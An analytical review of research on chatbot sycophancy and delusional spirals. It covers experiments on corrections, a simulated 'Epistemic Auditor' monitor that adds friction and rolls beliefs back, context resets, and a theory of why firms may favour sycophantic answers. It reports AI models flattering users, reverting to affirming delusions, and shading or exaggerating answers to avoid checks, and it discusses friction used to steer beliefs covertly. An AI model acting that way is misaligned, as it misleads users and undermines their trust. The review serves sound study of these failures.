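The experiments also give little sign that people divide sharply into two types. Among people who said the theory was very important to their worldview, belief still fell by an average of 8.0 points across the versions that used evidence. In data from an earlier experiment, the chatbot had a larger effect on people who scored higher for open-minded thinking, but it still lowered belief by about 12 points among those well below average. If evidence helps both groups, a chatbot could offer it to everyone without first sorting them.

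This carries over to spirals only in part. Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the main group of the first experiment, only 16.5% of those who started on the "true" side of the scale crossed to the "false" side. There is also plenty of published evidence against popular conspiracy theories, but a chatbot has almost no information for countering a user's false belief about their neighbour.

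Experiments on political opinions found a smaller effect. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied 3,285 people and found that brief conversations with a disagreeable chatbot made their views less extreme and less certain. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) puts the fall in extremity at 2.28 percentage points compared with a control group. When Rathje and colleagues had the chatbots leave out facts, the agreeing and disagreeing versions no longer differed in their effect on extremity, which again suggests that the evidence caused most of the effect.

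People who are corrected by a chatbot may not learn to spot false claims on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. Talking to a corrective chatbot raised their accuracy by 21% on average, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The sample is small, but a user who has learned to rely on a chatbot's corrections would be vulnerable if a later update made it more agreeable.

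Questions may keep users more involved than answers do. In Chen and Gero's experiment, people felt much more strongly that the writing was their own when they used the Socratic chatbot than when they used the ordinary one, and they later recalled about twice as much of it. They also took nearly twice as long. Nobody in the experiment was defending a false belief, so whether questions alone would weaken one remains untested.

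### Satisfaction and the freedom to leave

People tend to like a chatbot less when it challenges them, even if the challenge does them some good. Rathje and colleagues found that participants preferred sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw disagreeable ones as highly biased. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 4.56 for a chatbot that opposed the user, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's view and 5.49 for one that presented both sides. Some participants called the opposing chatbot pushy or rigid, while others trusted it less because it changed its position when questioned. The balanced chatbot's high score suggests that a company could lose less goodwill by introducing doubt without direct opposition.

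All six of Chen and Gero's friction designs increased frustration, but the increase was more than three times as large for a chatbot that hid its answer every 15 seconds as for one that asked users to draft their own answer first. People also found ways around the obstacles. One participant met a 20-word minimum for prompts by padding requests with strings of repeated letters. A validation-seeker could similarly learn to type a few words of doubt and carry on, and the monitor might then misclassify them as a growth-seeker.

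*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest trial with a challenging chatbot, which lasted three weeks. The trial assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. Compared with users of the challenging chatbot, users of the sycophantic one felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more certain of their own views. They were no more certain than users of the neutral chatbot.

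Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, but this doesn't settle whether users would leave, because participants received a bonus for finishing and the study offered no rival chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three styles and pick one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of people dropped out of the conversation that challenged their theory, compared with 2.4% of those chatting about something else. Both figures are low, but these participants were taking part in a survey, not looking for agreement.

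*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose among personalities, including a "friendly" one.

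Users can also stay and demand that a company remove the friction. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to bring back GPT-4o in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many objected to losing the choice of model, and one user wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), it later retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice.

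This episode is weaker evidence than it appears, because the posts came from only 381 accounts, GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides its pushback, and neither source shows how many people left. It does show that OpenAI's managers saw a less validating chatbot as a commercial risk, and a monitor that deliberately added friction would give them similar reasons to worry.

### Users who are right

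Beaumaster and Schrater acknowledge that their Auditor responds to how a belief is changing, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that her former partner is tracking her phone, and she is right. One dose of friction at the level used in the simulations would lower her confidence to about 82%. If other people have already dismissed her fears, she may find the challenge especially painful and resist it. The Auditor could then treat her as a validation-seeker.

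A monitor that flags people who resist its challenges could flag more growth-seekers than validation-seekers. Suppose it challenges 1,000 people, 5% of them validation-seekers, and 70% of the validation-seekers resist. Suppose 20% of the growth-seekers also resist because they are tired, in a hurry or right. The monitor would flag 35 validation-seekers and 190 growth-seekers, so 84% of those flagged would be growth-seekers. Challenging only people whose beliefs are hardening should improve these odds, but people also grow more certain when they learn something true. In the paper's simulations, the Auditor classified only 55.5% of users correctly.

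Ordinary misunderstandings make reactions even harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, found that 42% of cases of friction started with a vague request that the model then misread. A user who snaps at a chatbot may be annoyed at being misunderstood rather than at having a belief questioned.

### Friction as a way to steer beliefs

A company could also use friction to protect its own interests, a danger that Beaumaster and Schrater themselves raise. For example, a drug company's chatbot might talk to one customer who is 80% sure that a drug is safe and another who is 80% sure that it is harmful, and challenge only the second. If each challenge moves that customer's belief 30% of the way back to 50%, three challenges lower it to about 60%, while the first customer stays at 80%. The chatbot could do this without saying anything false,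 and each challenge could look like reasonable caution.

Beaumaster and Schrater recommend telling users that the monitoring is active. That would alert people to the practice but wouldn't reveal which conclusions meet resistance. Users whose views the company favours probably wouldn't notice a problem, since people in experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw agreement as unbiased. An outside auditor could test for uneven treatment by presenting the chatbot with opposite versions of the same belief, with equally strong evidence for each, and comparing how much resistance each version meets.

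## Belief Versioning: detecting a spiral and rolling it back

The Epistemic Auditor has to detect that a belief is hardening before it can add friction. Beaumaster and Schrater's main version, Belief Versioning, also saves a user's earlier, less certain beliefs and restores one if the user seems to resist being challenged. The idea comes from Git, which programmers use to save versions of their code and return to one that worked. Belief Versioning greatly reduced spirals in simulation, but the program could change a simulated user's belief by overwriting a number.

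### How the Auditor works

The simulated user is adapted from the informed user of Chandra and colleagues, who has beliefs about both the disputed question and the chatbot's sycophancy. The Auditor repeats these steps during the conversation:

1. **Measure the belief.** The Auditor reads the user's confidence in the false hypothesis and its average change over the last two turns. It does the same for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. On a yes-or-no question, entropy is about 0.69 for someone who is undecided, 0.33 at 90% confidence and 0.06 at 99%. The Auditor's figure also includes uncertainty about how sycophantic the chatbot is.
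2. **Look for a spiral.** The alarm goes off if confidence in the false hypothesis is rising by more than one percentage point a turn while entropy is falling by more than 0.02.
3. **Apply friction.** A dose of 0.3 moves the belief 30% of the way back to 50%, so a user at 80% drops to 71%.
4. **Save healthy states.** A state counts as healthy if confidence is between 10% and 90% and changing by less than two points a turn, and entropy is above 1.0.
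5. **Classify the response.** If the user's next belief is over five points further from 50% than friction alone would leave it, the Auditor records resistance. For the user at 80%, that means staying above 76%.
6. **Restore a saved state.** The Auditor adds one to the number of challenges resisted, adds two to the number made, and divides the first by the second. Above 0.7, it restores the latest healthy state. One resisted challenge gives 2/3, which is too low, but two out of two give 3/4.

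A simpler version, the Reactive Auditor, only measures, detects and applies friction. A third version, continuous control, estimates the risk of a spiral at each turn and, whenever that risk exceeds 0.3, applies friction in proportion to it.

Oddly, the definition of a healthy state can include a user who is steadily 89% sure of a falsehood, if she is unsure about the chatbot. It always excludes a user who has worked out exactly how sycophantic the chatbot is, because uncertainty about the neighbour alone contributes at most 0.69.

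Beaumaster and Schrater say that the Auditor has no information about which hypothesis is true. But they define the alarm to respond only to growing confidence in the false one, so it never triggers friction for users who are becoming sure of the truth. A real monitor couldn't make that distinction, so it would also add friction for some users who were right. The published results may therefore overstate how well the method would work when nobody knows the answer.

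### Results in simulation

The researchers ran 1,000 conversations of 50 turns for each version, with a sycophancy rate of 90%. They counted a spiral when confidence in the false hypothesis passed 90%.

| Version | Conversations that spiralled | Average final belief in the false hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Auditor | 53.6% | 54% |
| Reactive Auditor | 16.6% | 40% |
| Belief Versioning | 9.0% | 32% |
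| Continuous control | 0% | 50% |

These gains took few interventions. The Reactive Auditor intervened about four times per conversation, and Belief Versioning restored a saved state about once every two conversations.

The untreated rate is far above the limit of one in nine that holds, on average, for informed users at this threshold, and looks more like the result for naive users. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If its simulated users are less wary than intended, making them aware of sycophancy might alone prevent many of the same spirals.

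The Auditor did little better than guessing at telling validation-seekers from growth-seekers, with 55.5% accuracy against 50% for chance. It correctly identified 67.9% of validation-seekers, so if the two types were equally common, it correctly identified only about 43% of growth-seekers.

The classification rule can make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a growth-seeker at 60% accepts the friction, but the chatbot's next reply would otherwise have taken her to 69%. She ends up at about 63%, just above her cut-off of 62%, and the Auditor records resistance. A validation-seeker at 70% who undoes 60% of the friction ends up at about 68%, just below the cut-off of 69%, and appears to have accepted it. Beaumaster and Schrater also point out that friction itself moves the belief towards 50%, which looks like cooperation from the user. They suggest challenging the user first and waiting a turn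 before changing the belief.

In the simulation, validation-seekers spiralled in 38.7% of conversations and growth-seekers in 0.8%. Some gap was built in, because the simulation defines validation-seekers as users who undo 60% of any friction. Beaumaster and Schrater nevertheless present the 48-fold difference as evidence that friction separates the two types.

### The learning preservation criterion

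Continuous control eliminated spirals by holding beliefs near 50%, which also kept users from learning from good evidence. To catch such cases, Beaumaster and Schrater propose the learning preservation criterion, which fails any method that leaves the average final belief between 45% and 55%. This check is sensible, but an average can't show whether individual users have learned anything.

If half the users finish 1% sure of the falsehood and half finish 99% sure, the average is 50%, the same as if nobody had formed an opinion. The untreated conversations seem to have ended in a similar split. If the 53.6% of users who spiralled were still above 90% at the end, the rest must have averaged about 12% or less for the overall average to be 54%. The 54% average fails the stated rule, yet the paper's table marks it as a pass.

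A test in the appendix shows how misleading a "fail" can be. In this test, friction is only 1.2 times as burdensome for validation-seekers as for growth-seekers. The average was 49%, and 41.2% of users spiralled. By the same reasoning, the others averaged about 20% or less. Under the criterion, this counts as suppressed learning, although most users had probably formed a fairly firm view.

The criterion can also pass a method that leaves people badly misinformed. In a later test with GPT-4o, the researchers counted any average above 55% as a pass, and Belief Versioning passed even though its users finished, on average, 82% sure that an innocent neighbour was a spy.

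Measuring each user's distance from the truth would avoid these problems. The average squared error is 0.25 for users frozen at 50%, 0.49 for the group split between 1% and 99%, and 0.67 for users who are all 82% sure of the falsehood. Repeating the simulation with a neighbour who really is a spy would show whether the Auditor lets people reach a true but alarming conclusion.

### Two unexplained results

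The appendix varies how strongly validation-seekers resist friction. This setting appears only in their part of the model, so it shouldn't affect growth-seekers. Yet when it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the growth-seekers' spiral rate falls from 5.8% to 0.8%. If the two groups are roughly equal in size, a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. The drop also accounts for most of the 48-fold gap between the groups at 0.6. The gap is fourfold at 0.5, and it would have been less than sevenfold at 0.6 if the growth-seekers' rate had stayed at 5.8%.

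It is also unclear why Belief Versioning works so much less well at a sycophancy rate of 91% than at 90%. The spiral rate with it jumps from 9.0% to 21.3%, while the spiral rate without it rises only from 53.6% to 57.3%. The two sets of runs may have used different mixes of users, though the paper doesn't report whether the mix changed. An even mix of the two user types, at the spiral rates reported for each, would spiral about 20% of the time, close to the 21.3% figure.

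The same table shows a reduction of exactly 36.0 points at sycophancy rates of 91%, 93%, 95% and 97%. The reduction would normally vary by a couple of points across separate batches of 1,000 random conversations. The researchers write in the limitations section that they didn't test rates of 95% or 99%, but the appendix gives results for both. The 9.0% and the 48-fold gap are weak evidence until someone reruns the simulations with the public code.

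### The test with GPT-4o

The researchers also replaced the simulated bot with GPT-4o, instructed to be highly sycophantic. The user was still a formula, so a program had to turn each GPT-4o reply into evidence for or against the false hypothesis. About 40% of replies were ambiguous, so the researchers counted them both ways, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each version.

| Version | Spirals if ambiguous replies support the falsehood | Spirals if they don't |
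| --- | --- | --- |
| No Auditor | 100% | 55.8% |
| Reactive Auditor | 47% | 0% |
| Belief Versioning | 16.5% | 37% |

Belief Versioning does much better than the Reactive Auditor under one coding and much worse under the other. The main text includes only the first set of results. The appendix includes both, but no claim about which coding is more realistic. Under the second coding, the user model treats every reply that doesn't support the falsehood as evidence against it, so the paper is wrong to call that coding neutral. A neutral coding would leave the user's belief unchanged after an ambiguous reply, and the paper doesn't report one.

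The reversal could be partly because restoring a "healthy" state may return the user to a belief just under 90%, where a little more agreement is enough to cause another spiral. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't report which states the Auditor restored.

GPT-4o caused almost no spirals without the instruction to be sycophantic. Beaumaster and Schrater conclude that the danger comes from how companies configure their chatbots, especially companion apps, rather than from the underlying model. That seems too strong, since Allan Brooks spiralled while using ordinary ChatGPT. His conversation was also far longer and more varied than a 30-turn exchange with a formula.

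### Reading a real person's belief

The test with GPT-4o still changed the user's belief directly, but a company can change only what its chatbot writes and which earlier messages the model can see (its context). The company also has to infer the user's belief from text.

The alarm's threshold of one percentage point a turn requires very precise estimates of the user's belief. Suppose a monitor's estimates are typically off by five points in either direction, with independent errors each turn. Even if the user's belief isn't changing, it will appear to rise by more than one point a turn about 39% of the time. The alarm also requires falling entropy, but a real monitor would have to estimate entropy from the same uncertain reading of the user's messages.

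Some models have difficulty recognising delusions. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, simulated 16-turn conversations with distressed users, some of whom held delusional beliefs. They asked four open models to check for delusions before each reply. The least accurate, OLMo-3-7B, missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of turns in which the user was distressed but not delusional.

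The check was still useful when the researchers combined it with guidance on how to reply. Of the seven approaches, only this combination significantly reduced how often the open models confirmed delusions. The need for such a monitor also depends on the chatbot. Without extra help, the four open models confirmed delusions in 41% to 61% of turns, compared with less than 5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

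### Corrections during a conversation

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the Auditor's monitoring with real models. The researchers built simulated users from the posts of 1,166 people who had written often in Reddit communities about paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. Over 34 turns with GPT-5, the scores rose by an average of 0.021 a turn. When the researchers put the latest score into GPT-5's prompt before each reply, the scores fell by 0.019 a turn. They found similar reversals with two smaller models.

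These results suggest that a chatbot can respond to a running estimate of the user's state without retraining. But the simulated users were language models, which may follow a change of subject more readily than a person with a delusion would. A falling score shows only that the language has changed, and someone can stop mentioning a belief without giving it up.

A single correction seems to wear off quickly. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, November 2026) tested several corrections on models talking to simulated delusional users. One told the model to be honest, another told it that its replies had made the user more confident, and a third asked it to assess its own conduct. Each made the models push back explicitly, but when the user returned to the delusion, they were affirming it again within a few turns. The models didn't lack the necessary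 knowledge, since they criticised the same claims correctly outside the conversation.

Luthra proposes that the model keeps following the example of its own earlier agreement. He hasn't tested this, and most of his interventions used small samples and one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Aquilina and colleagues offer some support from a different set of models. In delusional conversations, longer runs of accepting the user's premise were associated with fewer attempts to direct the user toward help (a correlation of −0.44), while in conversations about distress alone they were associated with slightly more.

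The evidence for repeating a correction is mixed. In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared regular reminders to stay grounded with a single safety instruction and with no intervention. Over 12 turns, the reminders lowered endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. They did no better than the single instruction, but with only nine simulated users, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

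Reminders can work immediately on simpler problems. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a model that had gradually begun to exceed a word limit complied again as soon as a reminder restated the rules. The example ends there, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasted. A word limit is also easier to restore than doubt, because the user isn't arguing for longer answers with every message.

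### Resetting the chatbot's context

If a model keeps returning to a false belief because it agreed with it earlier, removing that part of the conversation may work better than adding a correction. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested this on 14 combinations of seven small open models and two sets of factual multiple-choice questions. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer with increasing force, and then Shnaidman tried to undo the effect. A combination counted as recovered if the model's answers returned almost exactly to what they were without the pressure.

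| Attempted repair | Combinations that recovered, out of 14 |
| --- | --- |
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system message warns about the earlier pressure | 2 |
| The model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A restatement of the factual task replaces the conversation | 12 |
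| The program deletes all the messages containing pressure | 14 |

Even when the user explicitly retracted what they had said, the model rarely recovered, because the earlier messages stayed in its context. On the harder set of questions, pressure raised Mistral-7B's average probability of the wrong answer from 9% to 92%. Asking the model to ignore the pressure lowered that probability only to 75%.

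Rolling back part of the conversation was less reliable than deleting all the pressure. Shnaidman examined five of the worst-affected combinations, in which the wrong answer was still 46 points more probable than normal after a reset request. Removing the most forceful message reduced this excess to 41 points, removing the two most forceful kinds reduced it to 28, and removing all the pressure eliminated it.

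A literal version of Belief Versioning would return the chatbot to an earlier point in the conversation, but that point may not be early enough. The Auditor can save a state as healthy when the user is already 80% sure of the false belief, and by then the context may contain dozens of messages supporting it. Restoring a point before the user first mentioned the belief might be safest, but it could also erase much that the user wants the chatbot to remember.

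A neutral summary could keep more of the useful information, as long as it replaces the original messages. When Aquilina and colleagues had models summarise the conversation but kept the full history too, the models became less likely to direct users to help and tended to confirm delusions more often. This may be because the summary repeated the delusion just before the model replied.

Adding strong evidence can improve accuracy without deleting any of the conversation. When Shnaidman kept the whole conversation and added trusted information based on the correct answers, accuracy was 93%, compared with 37% with only a reset request. This is an option only for beliefs on which such evidence exists.

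Shnaidman's models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the tests used scripted pressure, so larger commercial chatbots may recover more easily. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the user's insistence from that of the model's own earlier answers. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) provides similar evidence about verbal repairs from a different kind of experiment. After a conversation about chakras had shifted a model's internal representation of what was true, having the model criticise its own replies moved the representation only partway back towards the correct answers.

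Starting a new chat may not clear the influence of an old one if the product has a memory feature. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested systems that store information from earlier conversations and found that stored false beliefs made models more sycophantic. With the memory system Zep, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 24.8%, but only 15.7% when the assistant had pushed back in the earlier conversation. The memory had apparently kept the assistant's position as well as the user's claim. A company that restores an earlier conversation therefore needs to restore the memory from that time too.

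A reset can also remove information that makes a chatbot safer. Slashdot describes a test of five models with a user who showed signs of delusion, in which the safer models became more cautious as the conversation grew longer. Deleting the history could stop such a model from detecting that the user is at risk.

### What the person remembers

Restoring the chatbot's context to an earlier version does not change the user's memory. Someone who has spent weeks developing a theory can explain it again, or paste the old conversation into the new one. If the theory suddenly disappears from the chatbot's context, a suspicious user might even take that as proof of a cover-up. No published trial has tested automatic rollback on people in a delusional spiral.

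Experiments suggest that later evidence can undo a chatbot's effect on a person's belief. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which a chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. Arguing for a theory substantially raised belief in it, but a later correction reversed the increase.

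Such changes can also last. *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories* describes an earlier experiment in which three rounds of conversation with a chatbot cut belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Luthra's corrections held for only a few turns, but the two results are hard to compare because Luthra measured a change in the chatbot rather than in people. The participants also weren't returning every day to a chatbot that agreed with the theory. For a user in a spiral, a correction would have to survive the next conversation with the same chatbot.

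## Checking the chatbot's answers: how the choice of what to check changes what it says

Checking an answer against another source can protect the user, as it did when Allan Brooks turned to Gemini. It can also change which answers a company has reason to train its chatbot to give. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) proves that if users check surprising answers much more often than unsurprising ones, a company may do best with a sycophantic chatbot, even if nobody rewards agreement. The paper is entirely theoretical.

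### A company with a reputation to protect

Suppose an AI company advertises that its model answers 96% of graduate-level maths questions correctly. A user can learn little from that about how well the model handles law. The company wants her to think the model is just as reliable in law, because users choose the assistant they believe is best.

The user expects $50,000 in compensation for an injury, but the evidence the model finds points to $90,000. An honest estimate lies between the two. Cheng and Reshidi use "precision" for the weight, from 0 to 1, that the model's evidence should get relative to what the user already knows. With a precision of 0.5 the honest estimate is $70,000, and with 0.9 it is $86,000. Advertised precision is the precision the company claims, and domain precision is the precision a weaker model has on the user's topic.

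The user doesn't know whether she is talking to a model as precise as advertised or to a weaker one. The precise model is assumed to report honestly, but the company decides in advance how the weaker model turns its honest estimates into answers. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to her expectation than the honest estimate is (such as $60,000), and exaggerated if it is farther away (such as $77,000).

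She may then check the answer, which reveals the true figure. From the answer and any check, she judges how likely it is that she has the advertised model. The company wants the log-odds of this to be as high as possible on average, which amounts to minimising

loss = KL(Q, P) + C × E[a] + E[a × (y − t)²]/(2v).

Here E means an average over the weaker model's answers, and a is the chance that the user checks a given answer.

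- KL(Q, P) is the KL divergence of the weaker model's answers, Q, from the advertised model's answers, P. It measures how far the answers alone give the weaker model away. Honest answers from a weaker model stay closer to the user's expectation, so bold answers are evidence of quality. If her uncertainty has a standard deviation of $40,000, the advertised model is 4.4 times as likely as an honest weaker one to say $130,000, but only three-quarters as likely to say $50,000.
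- C × E[a] is the cost of checks on honest answers. A weaker model's honest estimates miss the truth by more, so a check hurts its reputation on average even if it hasn't distorted anything.
- The last term is the extra cost when a check exposes distortion. The answer is y, the honest estimate is t, and v is the variance of the truth around the advertised model's answers. Raising $70,000 to $77,000 adds about 0.15 to the cost of a check.

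One check lowers the user's log-odds that she has the advertised model by an average of C = ½(R − 1 − ln R), where R is (1 − domain precision)/(1 − advertised precision). With a domain precision of 0.5 and an advertised precision of 0.9, R is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so C = ½(5 − 1 − 1.61), or about 1.2. A drop of exactly this size would take her confidence from 50% to about 23%.

### Why equal checking leaves some exaggeration

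Cheng and Reshidi first prove that honest reporting is never the company's best policy, however users check, because small distortions carry almost no penalty. In the example, exaggerating every answer by 1% lowers the first part of the loss by about 0.0044. It raises the last part by only 0.00025, even if the user checks everything, because that part grows with the square of the distortion.

To make honesty optimal, a checking rule would have to cancel the gain at every possible answer. No rule can do this, because the advantage of a bold answer grows without limit as the answer moves further from what the user expects, while checking an honest answer lowers the chatbot's payoff by at most C on average.

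If the user checks every answer at the same rate, the company's best policy is to stretch all departures from her expectation by the same factor. For an honest estimate of $70,000 and a domain precision of 0.5, the paper's formula gives these answers:

| Share of answers the user checks | Advertised precision 0.9 | Advertised precision 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $76,800 | $78,100 |
| One in four | $73,300 | $70,700 |
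| All | $71,400 | $70,200 |

Checking one answer in four removes about half the exaggeration when advertised precision is 0.9 and more than 90% of it when it is 0.99. Cheng and Reshidi are therefore too pessimistic about the size of the problem when they conclude that more checking isn't a cure because equal checking "only trades flattery for exaggeration".

### Why checking surprises can produce sycophancy

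When the user checks surprising answers more often, the company can avoid some checks by moving answers towards what she expects. It still gains by imitating the advertised model, but it gives less weight to answers she is more likely to check. In the example, an answer she always checks gets 30% (e^−1.2) of the weight it would have if she never checked it. If this effect is strong enough, some answers will be closer to her view than the honest estimate is.

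The paper gives a sufficient condition for this. With precisions of 0.5 and 0.9, it implies that a gap of about 25 percentage points between the checking rates for surprising and unsurprising answers guarantees some sycophancy, provided checking rises steeply as answers depart from the user's expectation. Keeping advertised precision at 0.9 and varying domain precision gives:

| Domain precision | Average cost of checking an honest answer | Gap that guarantees some sycophancy |
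| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 68 points |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 38 points |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 25 points |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 38 points |
| 0.88 | 0.01 | No gap is large enough |

Sycophancy is therefore hardest to guarantee when the model is very weak or almost as good as advertised, and Cheng and Reshidi prove that it disappears in both limits. A very weak model's honest estimates barely differ from what the user already thinks, so the company has to spread them out to make the model look competent. If the model is almost as good as advertised, a check hurts the company so little that avoiding one is hardly worthwhile.

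The same company can gain from both sycophancy and exaggeration. In one of the paper's examples, domain precision is 0.3 and advertised precision is 0.97. The user never checks an answer that matches her view, and her checking rate rises towards 25% as answers become more surprising. The company's best policy is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's estimates and exaggerates the rest. If she checked a quarter of all answers regardless of surprise, the best policy would exaggerate every one by about 19%.

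Raising advertised precision makes sycophancy more widespread, because a check then reveals more about the weaker model. With domain precision at 0.5, raising advertised precision from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the average loss from a check from 1.2 to 22.5. Avoiding checks therefore becomes much more valuable, while the benefit of imitating the advertised model's bold answers stays limited. A high enough advertised precision makes the best policy sycophantic throughout any given range of estimates where checking rises with surprise.

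The theory also predicts differences between topics. Cheng and Reshidi cite studies in which models accepted users' wrong answers more often on international law than on elementary maths, and were more sycophantic on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. These patterns fit the theory, but they could also arise because raters' preferences differ by topic, and the paper doesn't test one explanation against the other.

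### Why older theories predict conformity

Earlier research suggested that a source worried about its reputation would tell people what they already believed. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006), consumers think more highly of a source that confirms their expectations, so news firms slant their reports towards those expectations.

Suppose a reader thinks a drug is 80% likely to be safe. A perfectly informed newspaper would call it safe 80% of the time. An honest newspaper that is right only 75% of the time would call it safe in 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% of cases and dangerous in 35%. Calling the drug dangerous is therefore evidence that a newspaper is less reliable, which gives a less reliable newspaper a reason to say "safe".

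Whether a source looks better by agreeing with its audience depends on what its report can express. A better source names the more likely option more often when it can only choose between two, but gives estimates farther from what the audience expects when it can report an estimate. By this reasoning, a chatbot that can only answer "yes" or "no" to whether a neighbour is spying may gain from agreeing with the user even if nobody checks its answer.

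Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when consumers receive independent evidence about the truth, but Cheng and Reshidi show that such evidence can cause sycophancy if users look for it mainly when an answer surprises them.

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) attributes workers' conformity to how firms judge them. In the basic model, as described in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss has a rough estimate of some number and wants a worker to find a better one. If no further evidence will appear, the boss can reward the worker only for coming close to the boss's own estimate, so the worker has a reason to report what the boss probably thinks. A user who judges a chatbot's answers purely by her own opinion creates a similar incentive, and an outside check would help.

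Prendergast argues that a firm may do better to avoid incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz disagree in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000), showing that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. A user on a flat subscription can't offer a chatbot such a contract, but a developer might be able to build something like it into a training reward.

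Advisers' incentive to exaggerate also depends on whether they know how accurate they are. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argue that someone who alone knows how accurate his information is may defy another person's instructions in order to look competent. Cheng and Reshidi similarly assume that the company knows its model's precision on each topic, and cite earlier work in which forecasters who don't know their own ability are conservative. A company that has never tested its model on compensation claims may therefore have less reason to exaggerate than Cheng and Reshidi's theory implies.

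### How well the assumptions fit chatbots

A company sets much of a chatbot's behaviour in advance through training, so it is plausible to assume that the company commits to a policy, but much less plausible to assume that users know what the policy is. If a user wrongly believed that every answer was honest, bolder answers would always look more impressive, and if no answers were checked, the company could gain by exaggerating without limit.

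This assumption also makes the distortion look less harmful than it would be in practice. A user who knew the policy and knew she had the weaker model could work out the honest estimate from its answer, but someone who simply believes the answer can't. The theory is therefore better for explaining why a company might distort answers than for measuring the harm.

In the model, the user's starting beliefs are also correct on average, and she judges a single answer. Neither is true of someone who has become convinced over several weeks that they cannot die. An honest answer would greatly surprise this person, which might strengthen the incentive to soften it, but the paper doesn't analyse users with badly mistaken beliefs.

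No published evidence shows that a company has tuned a chatbot to maximise this kind of reputation, but training on users' ratings could produce a similar result without anyone planning it. A user who checks a surprising answer and finds a mistake may press the thumbs-down button, but she doesn't notice a mistake that matches her opinion, so her rating doesn't penalise it.

The theory also takes users' checking habits as given. An appendix shows that a rational user who only wants an accurate estimate should check surprising answers less often, because those answers are more likely to come from the better model. Checking them more often is rational if the consequences of error grow quickly enough as answers become more surprising. For instance, a manager might be blamed only for mistakes that lead her to depart from the status quo. Even this argument assumes that the chatbot answers honestly,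 and a user who knew that it shaded its answers towards her view would have a reason to check more closely when it agreed with her.

### How people check chatbot answers

In surveys, most people say they check chatbot answers at least sometimes, but the share who say they always check varies. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly; 39 said they never verified answers and 14 said they always did. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always checked, 51% checked selectively and 11% never did. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, found that about three-quarters of Americans who answered a question on checking said they checked at least some of the time.

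Records of behaviour show less checking than many of these answers suggest. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges, and these reactions were concentrated in some conversations. The logs don't record searches outside the chat, so the true rate of checking could be higher. People often ignore the references a chatbot supplies. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of any system tested.

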